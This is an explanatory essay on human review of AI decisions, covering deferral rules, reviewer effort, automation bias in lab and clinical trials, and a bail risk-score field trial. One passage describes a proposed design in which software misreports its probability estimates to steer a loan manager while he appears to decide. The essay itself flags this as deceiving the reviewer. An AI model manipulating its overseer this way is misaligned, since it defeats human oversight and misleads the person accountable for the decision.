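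When GPT-4o put the probability at 50 per cent, people were right 62 per cent of the time. When it gave less than 33 per cent or more than 69 per cent, they would have done better to follow it. The best policy was therefore to let people decide the cases between 33 and 69 per cent and GPT-4o decide the rest. In a second experiment with 2,000 new participants, this policy was right 74.9 per cent of the time, compared with 73.3 per cent for GPT-4o alone and 72.3 per cent for people who decided every case with its help. On the cases that went to people, seeing GPT-4o's estimate made almost no difference.

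The 2026 version of the paper includes a prediction for a much better model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web access. The researchers estimate that having people decide every case raises accuracy slightly with GPT-4o, from 73.3 to 74.1 per cent, but lowers it with Sol, from 86.4 to 83.0 per cent, as the table above shows. Under the best policy, people still decide 13.9 per cent of the statements with Sol, compared with 45.5 per cent with GPT-4o, but this policy is only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than Sol alone. These figures assume that people would react to Sol's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's. If they learned to trust Sol more, they would reduce accuracy less.

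In the same model, a reviewer who weighed the AI's estimate and her own evidence correctly would never be less accurate than the AI. The case for automating decisions therefore depends on the mistakes people make in combining the two, and on the cost of their time. Agarwal and colleagues traced most of these mistakes to people's overconfidence in their own evidence. They estimated that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1.

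In an earlier experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Rajpurkar found that radiologists instead gave too little weight to the AI. They concluded that unless someone can correct such mistakes, most cases should go either to a person alone or to the AI alone, and few to a person with AI help. This counts against the usual arrangement, in which a person sees a recommendation and then decides.

### When the AI's confidence is misleading

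Selective review depends on picking the right cases. In the example of 20 errors, the 100 cases sent to the reviewer must include at least 8 of them, or she will add more errors than she corrects. If the confidence estimates were no better than chance, the 100 cases would contain about 2 errors, and she would correct about one and add about five. Selective review also misses errors the AI makes with high confidence, because nobody looks at those cases.

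A high score is weak evidence by itself that an answer is right. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, studied systems in which one AI component proposes an answer and another scores it and sends it back for revision if the score is too low. They prove that a stricter pass mark does not always lower the error rate among the answers that pass. More rounds of revision produce more passing answers, but some of these may pass without being right.

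Cho and Sun have experts mark a sample of the answers that each candidate rule would release without review. They approve a rule only if the marks give strong statistical evidence that errors among the released answers stay within a set limit, and then choose the approved rule that releases the most. They tested this on questions about financial reports, with a limit of 5 per cent. As the number of expert marks grew, the share of answers released rose from 2.5 to 24.2 per cent, with errors at around 1.2 per cent. Simple rules that released an answer after consistently high scores either broke the limit or released at most 1.3 per cent of answers.

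Marking the answers takes experts considerable work. To be 95 per cent sure that a single rule keeps errors below 5 per cent, an organisation needs 59 released answers in a row without a mistake, since 0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05. Testing several rules at once requires more answers. The guarantee also lasts only as long as the software and the mix of cases stay the same, so a bank would have to repeat the test after a software update or a recession.

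### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold doesn't account for how accurate the person is. Suppose software is right about 70 per cent of self-employed applicants and the underwriter is right about only 65 per cent. The threshold would send her these cases because the software's confidence is low, and the results would get worse. For workers from a local factory, the software might be right 90 per cent of the time and the underwriter, who knows which departments are closing, 97 per cent. Sending her these cases would improve the results, even though the software's confidence in them is fairly high.

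Computer scientists call the solution learning to defer. Developers collect past cases, along with the correct answers and a human expert's decisions. They use this data to train a predictor and a second component, often called a rejector, that chooses who handles each case. Training penalizes the system if the predictor is wrong on a case the system keeps, or if the expert was wrong on a case it hands over. The rejector learns to hand over the cases that the expert is more likely than the predictor to get right.

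This needs more data than a threshold does, because it requires both the expert's decision and the right answer for the same cases. It also assumes that experts will keep deciding as they did before. An underwriter who no longer sees easy cases may become more careful or more tired, and she may also learn something from the fact that the system sent her a case. Agarwal and colleagues found a version of this problem. People without AI help correctly judged 61 per cent of the statements that GPT-4o rated as probably false, but 73 per cent once they had a rough signal of its rating. Someone who used the first figure to divide the work would have underestimated how accurate people would be with that signal.

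Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, apply a similar idea within a single case and ask which parts of it a person should examine. Under simple assumptions, the value of a human opinion on one part is how much that opinion varies in ways the AI's score does not predict, multiplied by the square of this leftover variation's effect on the outcome. If an AI rates every applicant's business plan too generously but ranks the plans as a person would, a person can add little, since anyone can subtract the excess from the scores. A person can add a lot if the AI gives every plan the same score, because that score predicts none of the variation in the person's opinions.

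Tan and colleagues tested the rule on 3,408 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, splitting each review into ten aspects such as originality and clarity. Human opinions on three aspects, combined with AI scores on all ten, predicted the reviewers' overall score almost as well as human opinions on all ten. Another AI extracted the human opinions from existing reviews, so no reviewer actually rated just three aspects. They accept that this probably makes the results look too good. The best three aspects were also the same for every paper in this test, so a fixed checklist would have done just as well.

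### When help makes people stop looking

The break-even formula treats the reviewer's effort as given, but Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) model it as a choice in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, an employer wants to find the best of several options. An AI finds the employer's favourite with a fixed probability. An employee can also search, but searching takes effort, and her own favourite may be a different option.

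In a simple example using their formulas, the employee's favourite option is worth 80 per cent as much to the employer as the employer's own favourite, and the employee is equally happy with either. Without an AI, she searches hard enough to be certain of success, and the employer gets 80 per cent of the possible value. With an AI that succeeds 40 per cent of the time, she relies on it and searches less, so her own chance of success drops to 60 per cent. The employer then gets only 64 per cent of the possible value if she makes the final choice, and 69 per cent if the AI does. The AI has to succeed more than 75 per cent of the time before the employer gains anything from it.

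If the employee prefers her own choice to the AI's, she searches harder when she has the final say. An employer may therefore do best to give her the final say even though the AI's choices are closer to what the employer wants. This works only while the AI is fairly weak. In this example, the AI should have the final say once its success rate is higher than 80 per cent, the value of the employee's favourite.

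Oddly, the model implies that an employer might choose a less reliable AI than it could have, or one that picks options the employee dislikes, so that she works harder to avoid them. Athey and colleagues call the second kind "antagonistic AI". In a welfare office, this would harm claimants whenever the official failed to intervene. Slipping in test cases with known answers and rewarding officials who catch the AI's mistakes seems a much better way to keep them alert.

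How much effort drops depends on the work. In the fact-checking experiment, people spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when GPT-4o rated it as certainly true than when its rating was inconclusive, but this had only a small effect on the quality of what they found out for themselves.

Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) prove in *Does AI Help or Harm?* that even a perfectly rational reviewer can make worse decisions with advice. They imagine a doctor who hears the AI's opinion and then chooses how much to investigate before treating a patient. Treatment helps a low-risk patient a little and a severely ill patient a lot, but it seriously harms a patient with a third condition. Without the AI's opinion, the doctor is unsure enough to order tests. With it, she may feel confident enough to skip them, even though they would have led to better decisions on average. She is no worse off herself,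 because she saves the effort of testing, but her patients are worse off on average.

In the model, when there are only two possible states of the world, such as a borrower repaying or not repaying, advice can make the person investigate less but never makes the final decisions worse on average. With three or more states, advice can do harm, and where it can, decisions may get worse before they get better as the advice becomes more informative. A modest improvement in an AI system may therefore lead to worse decisions.

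### What to tell the reviewer

If people react to recommendations in predictable ways, designers can plan for those reactions. McLaughlin and Spiess let the software recommend yes, recommend no or stay silent. They divide the result into a triage effect and a response effect. The triage effect is what would happen if the manager followed every recommendation and, when the software was silent, decided as she would have without it. The response effect is the difference her actual behaviour makes. It is positive when she uses private information to override a bad recommendation, and negative when she rejects a good one.

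Designers can estimate the triage effect from past data if those data include the outcomes and the manager's unaided decisions. The response effect is harder to estimate because it can change with each new design. For example, a manager will probably take "hire" less seriously from software that recommends everybody. McLaughlin and Spiess simplify the problem by assuming that a recommendation can only move her towards what it recommends. Under that assumption, a recommendation changes her decision only if she would have decided otherwise and is willing to follow it. The software should therefore learn from the mistakes she makes unaided and make no recommendation where her judgment is better.

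An online experiment tested this by having people make 25 imaginary hiring decisions. The best software was designed on the assumption that people follow advice only when they are unsure. People who used it did better than both people alone and the best algorithm alone. Researchers call this result complementarity.

Private information makes such software harder to train. Bordt and von Luxburg consider a machine that chooses among many possible rules for giving advice and learns only from how the human's decisions turn out. Those outcomes don't show what she would have done after different advice, so in the worst case the machine has to try its rules more or less one by one. Its losses while learning can then grow with the square root of the number of rules. Without private information, and if each side understood how the other decides, the losses would grow with the square root of that number's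 logarithm. For a million rules, the two square roots are 1,000 and about 3.7.

Software can also highlight facts instead of recommending a decision. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) simulated this with data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis. Software chose up to ten facts about each home, and a simulated person made the best guess about the rest. Choosing the facts separately for each home cut errors by more than half compared with always showing the same ten. It also did better than showing all 43 facts, because some facts mislead a person who takes them at face value. Real reviewers may behave differently, but a clear advantage of this approach is that they can check a highlighted fact against the file.

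Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, show that software that ignores gender can lead to larger gaps between men and women than software that uses it. This happens if the reviewer overestimates how much the sexes differ, because a score that ignores gender does nothing to correct her belief.

Software could also report something other than its true estimate. Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, describe a loan manager who treats an 80 per cent chance of repayment as if it were 67 per cent. If the software reports 94 per cent instead, he acts as if the chance were 80. This works in their model because he has no private information and doesn't know about the adjustment. Once he finds out, the software can usefully report only a rough range. At a bank that did this, the employee would appear to decide while the software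 controlled the result. This is close to nominal review, and it also deceives the reviewer.

### Waiting for the reviewer

Review also takes time, and the delay can be far longer than the review itself. Suppose a reviewer can clear an average of 12 cases an hour, or one every 5 minutes. If cases arrive at random at an average of 10 an hour, each takes an average of 30 minutes from arrival to decision, 25 of them spent waiting. If arrivals rise by 15 per cent, to 11.5 an hour, the average time from arrival to decision quadruples to 2 hours.

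In the simplest model of a queue, the average time in hours that a case spends waiting and under review is 1 divided by the difference between the number of cases the reviewer can clear in an hour and the number that arrive. As that difference shrinks, the time rises sharply. If she can clear 12 cases an hour and 12 arrive, the queue grows without limit, because she can't make up the time she loses when no cases are waiting.

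The model assumes one reviewer who takes cases in order and never stops, independent arrivals, and review times that vary widely around the average. If every case took exactly 5 minutes, the average wait at 10 arrivals an hour would halve to 12.5 minutes. If cases arrived in batches or overnight, the wait would be longer. The least realistic assumption is that the reviewer keeps the same pace as the queue grows. If she cut her time from 5 minutes a case to 4, the delay at 11.5 arrivals an hour would drop from 2 hours to 17 minutes. Her manager would notice the shorter queue at once, but probably not the errors she had stopped catching.

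Selective review reduces her workload without rushing her. If only a tenth of those 11.5 cases reached her, and each took twice as long because it was harder, their average time would be about 12 minutes, and the other nine-tenths wouldn't wait at all.

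## What controlled experiments find

A bank can't tell from its own records how many errors its reviewers correct and how many they add. Researchers can find out in an experiment, because they know the right answers and choose who sees the AI's advice. Much of the older research, however, compared people with models instead of measuring how well the two worked together.

### People against models

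*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies that compared predictions or diagnoses by professionals, such as doctors and psychologists, with those of a statistical rule. The rules were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, the rules did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, and the professionals did substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, the two did about equally well.

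AI systems now win some of these contests by much more. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* that compared doctors with MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes it as a simulated panel of clinical experts. An earlier paper on the system, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), describes the test, which turned 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. The doctor or the system decided which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis, while a separate language model supplied the findings on request.

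EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of the complex cases. Doctors scored 36 per cent with textbooks and online references, and 22 per cent without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and doctors 47 per cent. References made a difference of 14 points, and the doctors could not consult specialists as they normally would, so the size of the gap depends partly on the test conditions. The gap was smaller in a study described in Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026), in which an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67 per cent of emergency cases, compared with 55 per cent for physicians.

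A hospital can't tell from these scores alone whether a doctor should review the system's diagnoses. Suppose a doctor and MAI-DxO each work through 100 of the difficult cases and get 36 and 83 right. If MAI-DxO also gets all of the doctor's 36 right, her diagnoses can't correct any of its errors. If her 36 include all 17 cases that it gets wrong, someone who always knew which of the two to believe would get all 100 right. Even then, the doctor doesn't know which 17 diagnoses are wrong, and she has to pick them out from among 83 correct ones, 64 of which she would have got wrong herself.

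### People and AI together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, found 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of a person alone, an AI alone and the two together. They drew 370 comparisons from these experiments. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the review is mostly about the last mile.

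To compare results as different as diagnoses and house price estimates, they used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary. A *g* of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

People with AI did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23), so on average an organisation would have got better results by using only the better one. Which comparison matters depends on what the organisation is free to do. The first is reassuring for a hospital that must have a doctor make the diagnosis, but a bank that could let its software decide should consider the second.

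The table breaks down the second comparison.

| Experiments | Average *g* against the better of person or AI alone | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something, such as text or an image | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Person better than AI when alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than person when alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

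The last two rows matter most for final review. One study that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss used the same screen, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. When the task was to identify birds, the AI was also right 73 per cent of the time, but people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and people with the AI 90 per cent. People with the AI must therefore have corrected at least 17 of its 27 errors in every 100 bird pictures.

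Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. This is plausible, though they didn't test it directly. If it's true, the many reviewers who check software that outperforms them may be poor at telling when to trust it.

Picking whichever of the two scored higher in the same experiment slightly overstates the winner's performance when the scores are close, since some of its lead may be luck. The results also varied between experiments far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to any particular office.

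Telling the reviewer how confident the AI was and explaining its answer are both popular ways to help, but neither made a significant difference on average. Dividing the parts of the task between the person and the AI in advance looked better (*g* = 0.22), but only three experiments had tried it and the result could easily be due to chance.

### Whether newer AI changes the result

The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues ends in mid-2023, so it mostly covers systems that sorted or scored things, not language models. Results may also have been improving. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the difficulty of overseeing AI, notes that the review found no overall gain or loss in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone.

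The hint did not hold up when Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with almost entirely new studies. People using generative AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The loss persists, but the confidence intervals for the old and new losses overlap, so the newer figure doesn't show that the problem has grown.

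For the new review, AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each of three stages. A larger weakness is that very few experiments measured the AI alone. The review contains 1,955 comparisons with people alone, but only 171 with the better of person or AI. It also leaves out papers that have not yet passed peer review, so it probably covers few recent models. If newer models are further ahead of the people who check them, the earlier pattern suggests that the losses will be larger.

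Experiments in which the person and the AI handled different parts of a task had significantly better results on both comparisons. However, the researchers didn't assign tasks to this arrangement at random, so it may have been used on easier tasks.

### Feedback

Most people in these experiments had little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and finds that the typical experiment had a single session with 30 cases, no practice and no feedback. Participants therefore never found out whether their decisions had been right.

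Only 10 of the 74 papers included a condition with feedback. In those conditions, people working with AI did slightly better on average than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = 0.12). Without feedback, they did worse (*g* = −0.17). Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the evidence for a difference between them is weak.

The result is more striking where the AI explained its answers. Giving explanations without feedback was associated with a clear loss (*g* = −0.31), while giving both was associated with an apparent gain (*g* = 0.30), though the gain rests on 24 comparisons and the true figure could be below zero. A likely reason is that an explanation sounds equally convincing whether the answer is right or wrong, so reviewers need to see enough results to learn which explanations to distrust.

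None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them could be responsible. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that vary feedback directly. They also accept that feedback works best when it is accurate and quick. An underwriter waits years to learn whether a borrower repays. A radiologist may get a biopsy result within days for a patient she recalled, but hear nothing about one she sent home. An employer may therefore have to create feedback where it would help most, by having experts recheck a sample of cases.

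### How radiologists weigh an AI's opinion

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence of what reviewers do wrong, which the average results don't show. In its experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford's health system. The experiment separately varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's estimate of the chance of disease and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI had not used.

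Few chest conditions have a definitive test, so the researchers took the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, but showing them its estimates did not make them more accurate on average.

Showing radiologists the clinical history did improve their accuracy, which is good evidence that private information can be valuable. But combining the AI's estimate with the radiologist's own opinion offered only a limited gain. The best possible combination would have been more accurate than 86 per cent of radiologists, while the AI alone was more accurate than 78 per cent.

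The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's, and only 16 per cent of those who answered a survey afterwards thought the AI was inaccurate. The AI improved their diagnoses when its predictions were highly confident and made them worse when its predictions were uncertain. It also helped in cases where the radiologist was uncertain, but did harm where she was already confident.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this pattern to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight compared with their own opinion, and they treated the two as independent although both were based on the same X-ray.

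The second mistake, treating the AI's estimate as fresh evidence, is easy to make. Suppose a patient has a 50 per cent chance of having a disease, and the radiologist sees a shadow on the X-ray that raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. The AI also reports 80 per cent because it has detected the same shadow. The radiologist has learned nothing new and should stay at 80 per cent. If she treats the AI's estimate as fresh evidence, she multiplies four by four and gets odds of 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. If she gives it half the weight that fresh evidence deserves, she multiplies four by two and gets 8 to 1, or 89 per cent.

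In this example, her distrust partly cancels out the double-counting, so a training course that only taught her to trust the AI more would make her estimate worse. Double-counting can make AI help harmful on average, but the researchers prove that distrust alone never would, because a radiologist who gave the AI too little weight would still gain something from it. Employers who worry only about whether staff trust the AI too much or too little may therefore overlook double-counting, the more damaging mistake.

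### The right to adjust

People can be more willing to use software when they can change its recommendations, even if they change them badly. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested this online with 292 participants. In a prediction task, participants could rely on either an algorithm or an equally accurate fellow participant. Some had to accept the recommendation unchanged, while others could adjust it.

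Participants chose the algorithm 66 per cent of the time, which is some evidence against a general aversion to algorithms. Being able to adjust its recommendation increased their preference for the algorithm by 7 percentage points but made the final decisions less accurate. Participants were less likely to adjust the recommendation when it was furthest from the truth.

The extra uptake did not improve accuracy in this experiment, because the human alternative was equally accurate. In an office where the software was much better than the staff and the staff were free to ignore it, the benefit of greater uptake might outweigh the harm from a few bad adjustments. Sele and Chugunova likewise expect the balance to depend on how reliable the software is, how expert the reviewer is, and whether she can examine the information behind the recommendation.

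### Biased hiring advice

People often propose human review as a safeguard against discrimination by software, so it matters whether reviewers resist biased advice. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job applicants for 16 occupations, using CVs that showed equal qualifications. Some participants also saw recommendations from a simulated AI that favoured one racial group.

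Without advice, or with neutral advice, people chose white and non-white applicants at similar rates. With biased advice, they tended to choose the group it favoured. When the bias was severe, they followed the advice in up to 90 per cent of cases. The direction of the bias made little difference, which suggests that participants were following the AI rather than using it to excuse their own preferences.

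This may overstate the problem. If two applicants are equally good, a participant loses nothing by letting the software break the tie, and she might resist if it recommended someone obviously worse. A person who sees only one shortlist also can't notice that the same group keeps losing. An employer is more likely to find this kind of bias by comparing hundreds of recommendations than by asking a manager to check each one.

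### Doctors with language models

Trials with doctors show that an AI's advantage can be lost when a doctor makes the final decision. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 physicians on written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. Their median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

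The experiment tested more than how well doctors review GPT-4's answers, because the doctors also had to decide what to ask it. When GPT-4 worked alone, the researchers gave it the full case and carefully written instructions. Some of the gap may come from poor questions rather than from doctors rejecting good answers.

A second trial by many of the same researchers, published in 2025, had a better result. In it, 92 physicians answered questions about managing patients, such as whether to order another test or start treatment, which may have several reasonable answers. Those who used GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than those who did not, and about as well as GPT-4 alone. They also spent roughly two minutes longer on each case.

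*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested what happens when the model is wrong, which neither of the earlier trials was designed to do. The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course in using AI. Half received ChatGPT advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. They scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for doctors whose advice had no planted errors. Both groups were free to ignore the advice, and their training had covered the need to check it.

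The AI was wrong in half of all cases, far more often than most hospitals would tolerate. This exposed participants to more bad advice, but also gave them more chance to notice that the AI was unreliable.

### Judging first and slowing down

If advice pulls reviewers towards the AI's mistakes, one remedy is to have them judge the case before they see it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments based on RisCanvi, a system in Catalonia that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Officials see the system's assessment and then validate or modify it, without first recording their own opinion. In the experiments, participants judged defendants and received advice from a supposed AI system either before or after giving their own judgment. Wrong advice made them less accurate, particularly when it came first.

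Whether people judged before or after seeing the AI's opinion mattered less in a trial with better advice. Everett and colleagues, in *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), had 70 clinicians diagnose written cases with a specially adapted chatbot. Those who saw its opinion first scored 85 per cent on average and those who gave their own first scored 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians with ordinary references scored 75, and the AI alone scored 90. Judging first protects people from the AI's errors, but it may also make them attached to their own errors, so it should help most where the AI is often wrong.

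The method also saves no labour, the same problem Adams and Clyde warned about with thorough review. An organisation could use it on only a sample of cases, which would also show how accurate its reviewers are without help.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared judging first with two less demanding ways to make people reflect. They asked 199 people online to change the ingredients of meals, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide before seeing the advice, some had to press a button to see it, and some had to wait while the software appeared to be working. People in these groups followed wrong advice less often than people who simply saw a recommendation with an explanation.

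Participants still followed the AI's advice fairly often, and they disliked the most effective designs most. The benefit also went mainly to people who enjoy thinking hard, so the reviewers who most need to slow down may gain least. Staff who dislike a delay will also look for ways around it, and an experiment of less than an hour gives them little time to find any.

### When errors are rare

A more accurate AI leaves its reviewer fewer errors to find, and people are bad at finding things they seldom see, as Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*. Volunteers looked for tools among overlapping objects, a task similar to screening luggage. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when 1 in 100 did.

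The effect also occurs in experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped mammograms with known results into the ordinary workload of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers, but only 12 per cent when they read the same images in a session where half of the patients had cancer.

Reviewing AI recommendations resembles the tasks in these studies in the way that matters, because both involve a long series of cases in which the right response is nearly always to do nothing. However, neither study involved AI, and a wrong loan recommendation is quite different from a spanner in a suitcase.

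Such errors occur partly because people who rarely see a target demand more evidence before reporting one, not just because they get bored. They therefore also raise fewer false alarms. This adjustment is sensible if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, but dangerous when a miss is much worse, as it is with cancer.

Planting errors can help reviewers keep catching real ones when real ones are rare. Airports similarly project images of weapons onto the X-rays of real bags. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies that did little. However, short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped volunteers keep finding targets when they returned to a long run of pictures with very few.

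A bank could do the same by giving its underwriters false recommendations with known answers and telling them afterwards which ones they missed. It would have to remove the planted cases before they affected a real applicant, and check whether underwriters began overturning more correct recommendations. Suppose the software gets 10 of 1,000 cases wrong, and planted errors raise the share that an underwriter catches from 50 to 80 per cent. She now corrects 8 errors instead of 5. If the planted errors also make her more suspicious, so that she overturns 1.5 per cent of correct recommendations instead of 0.4 per cent, she adds about 15 errors instead of 4. Planting errors is then worthwhile only if the extra errors she catches are, on average, almost four times as bad as the extra ones she adds.

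Even without that problem, planted errors have a useful side effect. They let the organisation measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

### What changes outside the laboratory

Nobody loses a home or goes without treatment because of a decision in these experiments. This might make participants careless, but the radiology study gives some reason to doubt it. Its participants knew that the patients were past cases, and they were about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who had originally diagnosed them. Stakes may matter more for whether people tend to accept or reject the software's advice. An underwriter has a reason to accept it that volunteers don't have if her manager will blame her for a bad loan she approved against that advice.

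Workload is harder to reproduce. The radiologists had no time limit, and most volunteers do one task at a time. *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced 'Complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports a flight-simulator experiment in which people missed many failures of a consistently reliable automatic system when they had to monitor it while doing two other jobs. They detected failures well when monitoring was their only job. Experiments that give reviewers a single task may therefore overstate how vigilant they would be in a busy office.

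An experiment with thirty cases in one sitting also reveals little about habit. An official who has approved the same software's recommendations for two years may have learned exactly where it goes wrong, which would improve accuracy, or may have stopped reading the files, which would reduce it.

Laboratory tasks may also understate what a good reviewer can do. A person judging hotel reviews has only the text given to the software, while an official in a welfare office can telephone the claimant and get information the software lacks. Clinical history helped in the radiology experiment, which shows that such information can improve decisions, but an official with a minute for each file won't have time to call.

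## Randomised trials in courts, clinics and public agencies

Researchers run trials in working institutions to find out how much the differences between a laboratory and a real office matter. They choose at random which cases come with the AI's advice, and the officials otherwise do their usual work.

Randomly choosing which cases get AI advice matters because offices that adopt AI often change in other ways too. A welfare office might buy software and hire a better manager in the same year, and the manager might be the reason errors fall. If the advice appears in a random half of cases, the two halves should be alike in everything else.

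Unlike laboratory studies, most field trials compare people who have AI with people who don't, and never test the AI alone. This is because agencies often never learn the right answer in a case, and the law may forbid them to let software decide. These trials can show whether the advice helps the reviewer, but not whether the reviewer improves on the advice. In *Man and Machine*, a review of risk scores in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) warn that these questions can have different answers. For example, a score might predict better than judges do but change nothing because judges ignore it.

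### A risk score at bail hearings

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call a study in Dane County, Wisconsin, the first field trial of a risk score's effect on judges' decisions. At a first hearing after an arrest, the judge either releases the person on a signature or demands cash bail, a deposit the person must pay to get out. In a random half of hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment. This tool uses age, criminal history and the current charge to score the risk that someone will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation, which the judge may ignore.

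*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) was the first published analysis of the trial. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) then used 1,891 cases, about 40 per cent of those in the trial, to test whether the judge's decisions had become more accurate. It also reports how often the judge and the tool agreed.

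| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose release | 510 | 543 |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Judge chose release, tool chose cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Judge chose cash bail, tool chose release | 89 | 70 |

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who saw the recommendation followed it 70 per cent of the time, but by these counts, 70 per cent is how often judges agreed with it without seeing it. Seeing it raised agreement to about 76 per cent. Treating the whole 76 per cent as a sign of the tool's influence, or of automation bias, would greatly overstate the effect.

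The judge can err by releasing someone who then commits a crime or by demanding cash from someone who would have stayed out of trouble. Seeing the recommendation did not significantly change the rate of either error.

Nobody can observe what a person held for bail would have done if released, so needless demands for cash bail can't be counted directly. Ben-Michael and colleagues could still compare their rates in the two groups because the cases were divided at random. Suppose 75 per cent of arrestees in each group would stay out of trouble if released. If the judge correctly releases 60 per cent of all arrestees in one group and 62 per cent in the other, the judge needlessly demands cash from 15 and 13 per cent respectively. The researchers don't know the 75 per cent figure, so they can't calculate the 15 or the 13. But they can observe the 60 and the 62, which is enough to show that the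 rates of needless demands differ by two percentage points.

### What the score would have done alone

In Dane County, the tool never decided an arrestee's case by itself. Ben-Michael and colleagues could still estimate how well it would have performed alone, because they knew its recommendation in every case, including those where the judge didn't see it.

The analysis starts with the cases where the tool and the judge disagreed, because where they agreed, the tool alone would have made the same decision and the same mistakes. Among cases where the judge did not see the recommendation, there were 195 in which only the tool recommended cash bail and 89 in which only the judge imposed it.

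The judge released the 195, so their later behaviour is on record. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 55 of them committed a new crime and 140 did not. The tool alone would have avoided 55 errors but made 140 new ones, a net increase of 85.

The other 89 are harder to assess, because the judge demanded cash and nobody knows what they would have done on release. The researchers therefore calculate the limits between which the true difference must lie. If all 89 would have stayed out of trouble, the tool would have avoided 89 errors, and its error total would be 4 lower than the judge's. If all 89 would have committed crimes, its total would be 174 higher.

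The other half of the trial, in which the judge saw the recommendation, narrows the range. There the judge released slightly more of the people whom the tool would have released, and their behaviour is also on record. Cases were assigned at random, so the two halves should contain similar people. If more of these people went free and stayed out of trouble in the second half than in the first, the difference is probably the minimum number of the 89 who would also have stayed out of trouble. The researchers narrow the range further by accounting for each person's age, sex, race and criminal record.

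The researchers found that the tool alone would have demanded cash needlessly from significantly more people than the judge did, without clearly releasing fewer people who went on to commit crimes. Whether the tool was worse overall depends on how bad each error is. The judge was clearly better if a needless demand for cash is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. Below that ratio the results were inconclusive, and no ratio the researchers tried clearly favoured the tool. In the 2024 version by Ben-Michael and colleagues, the threshold was 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crime.

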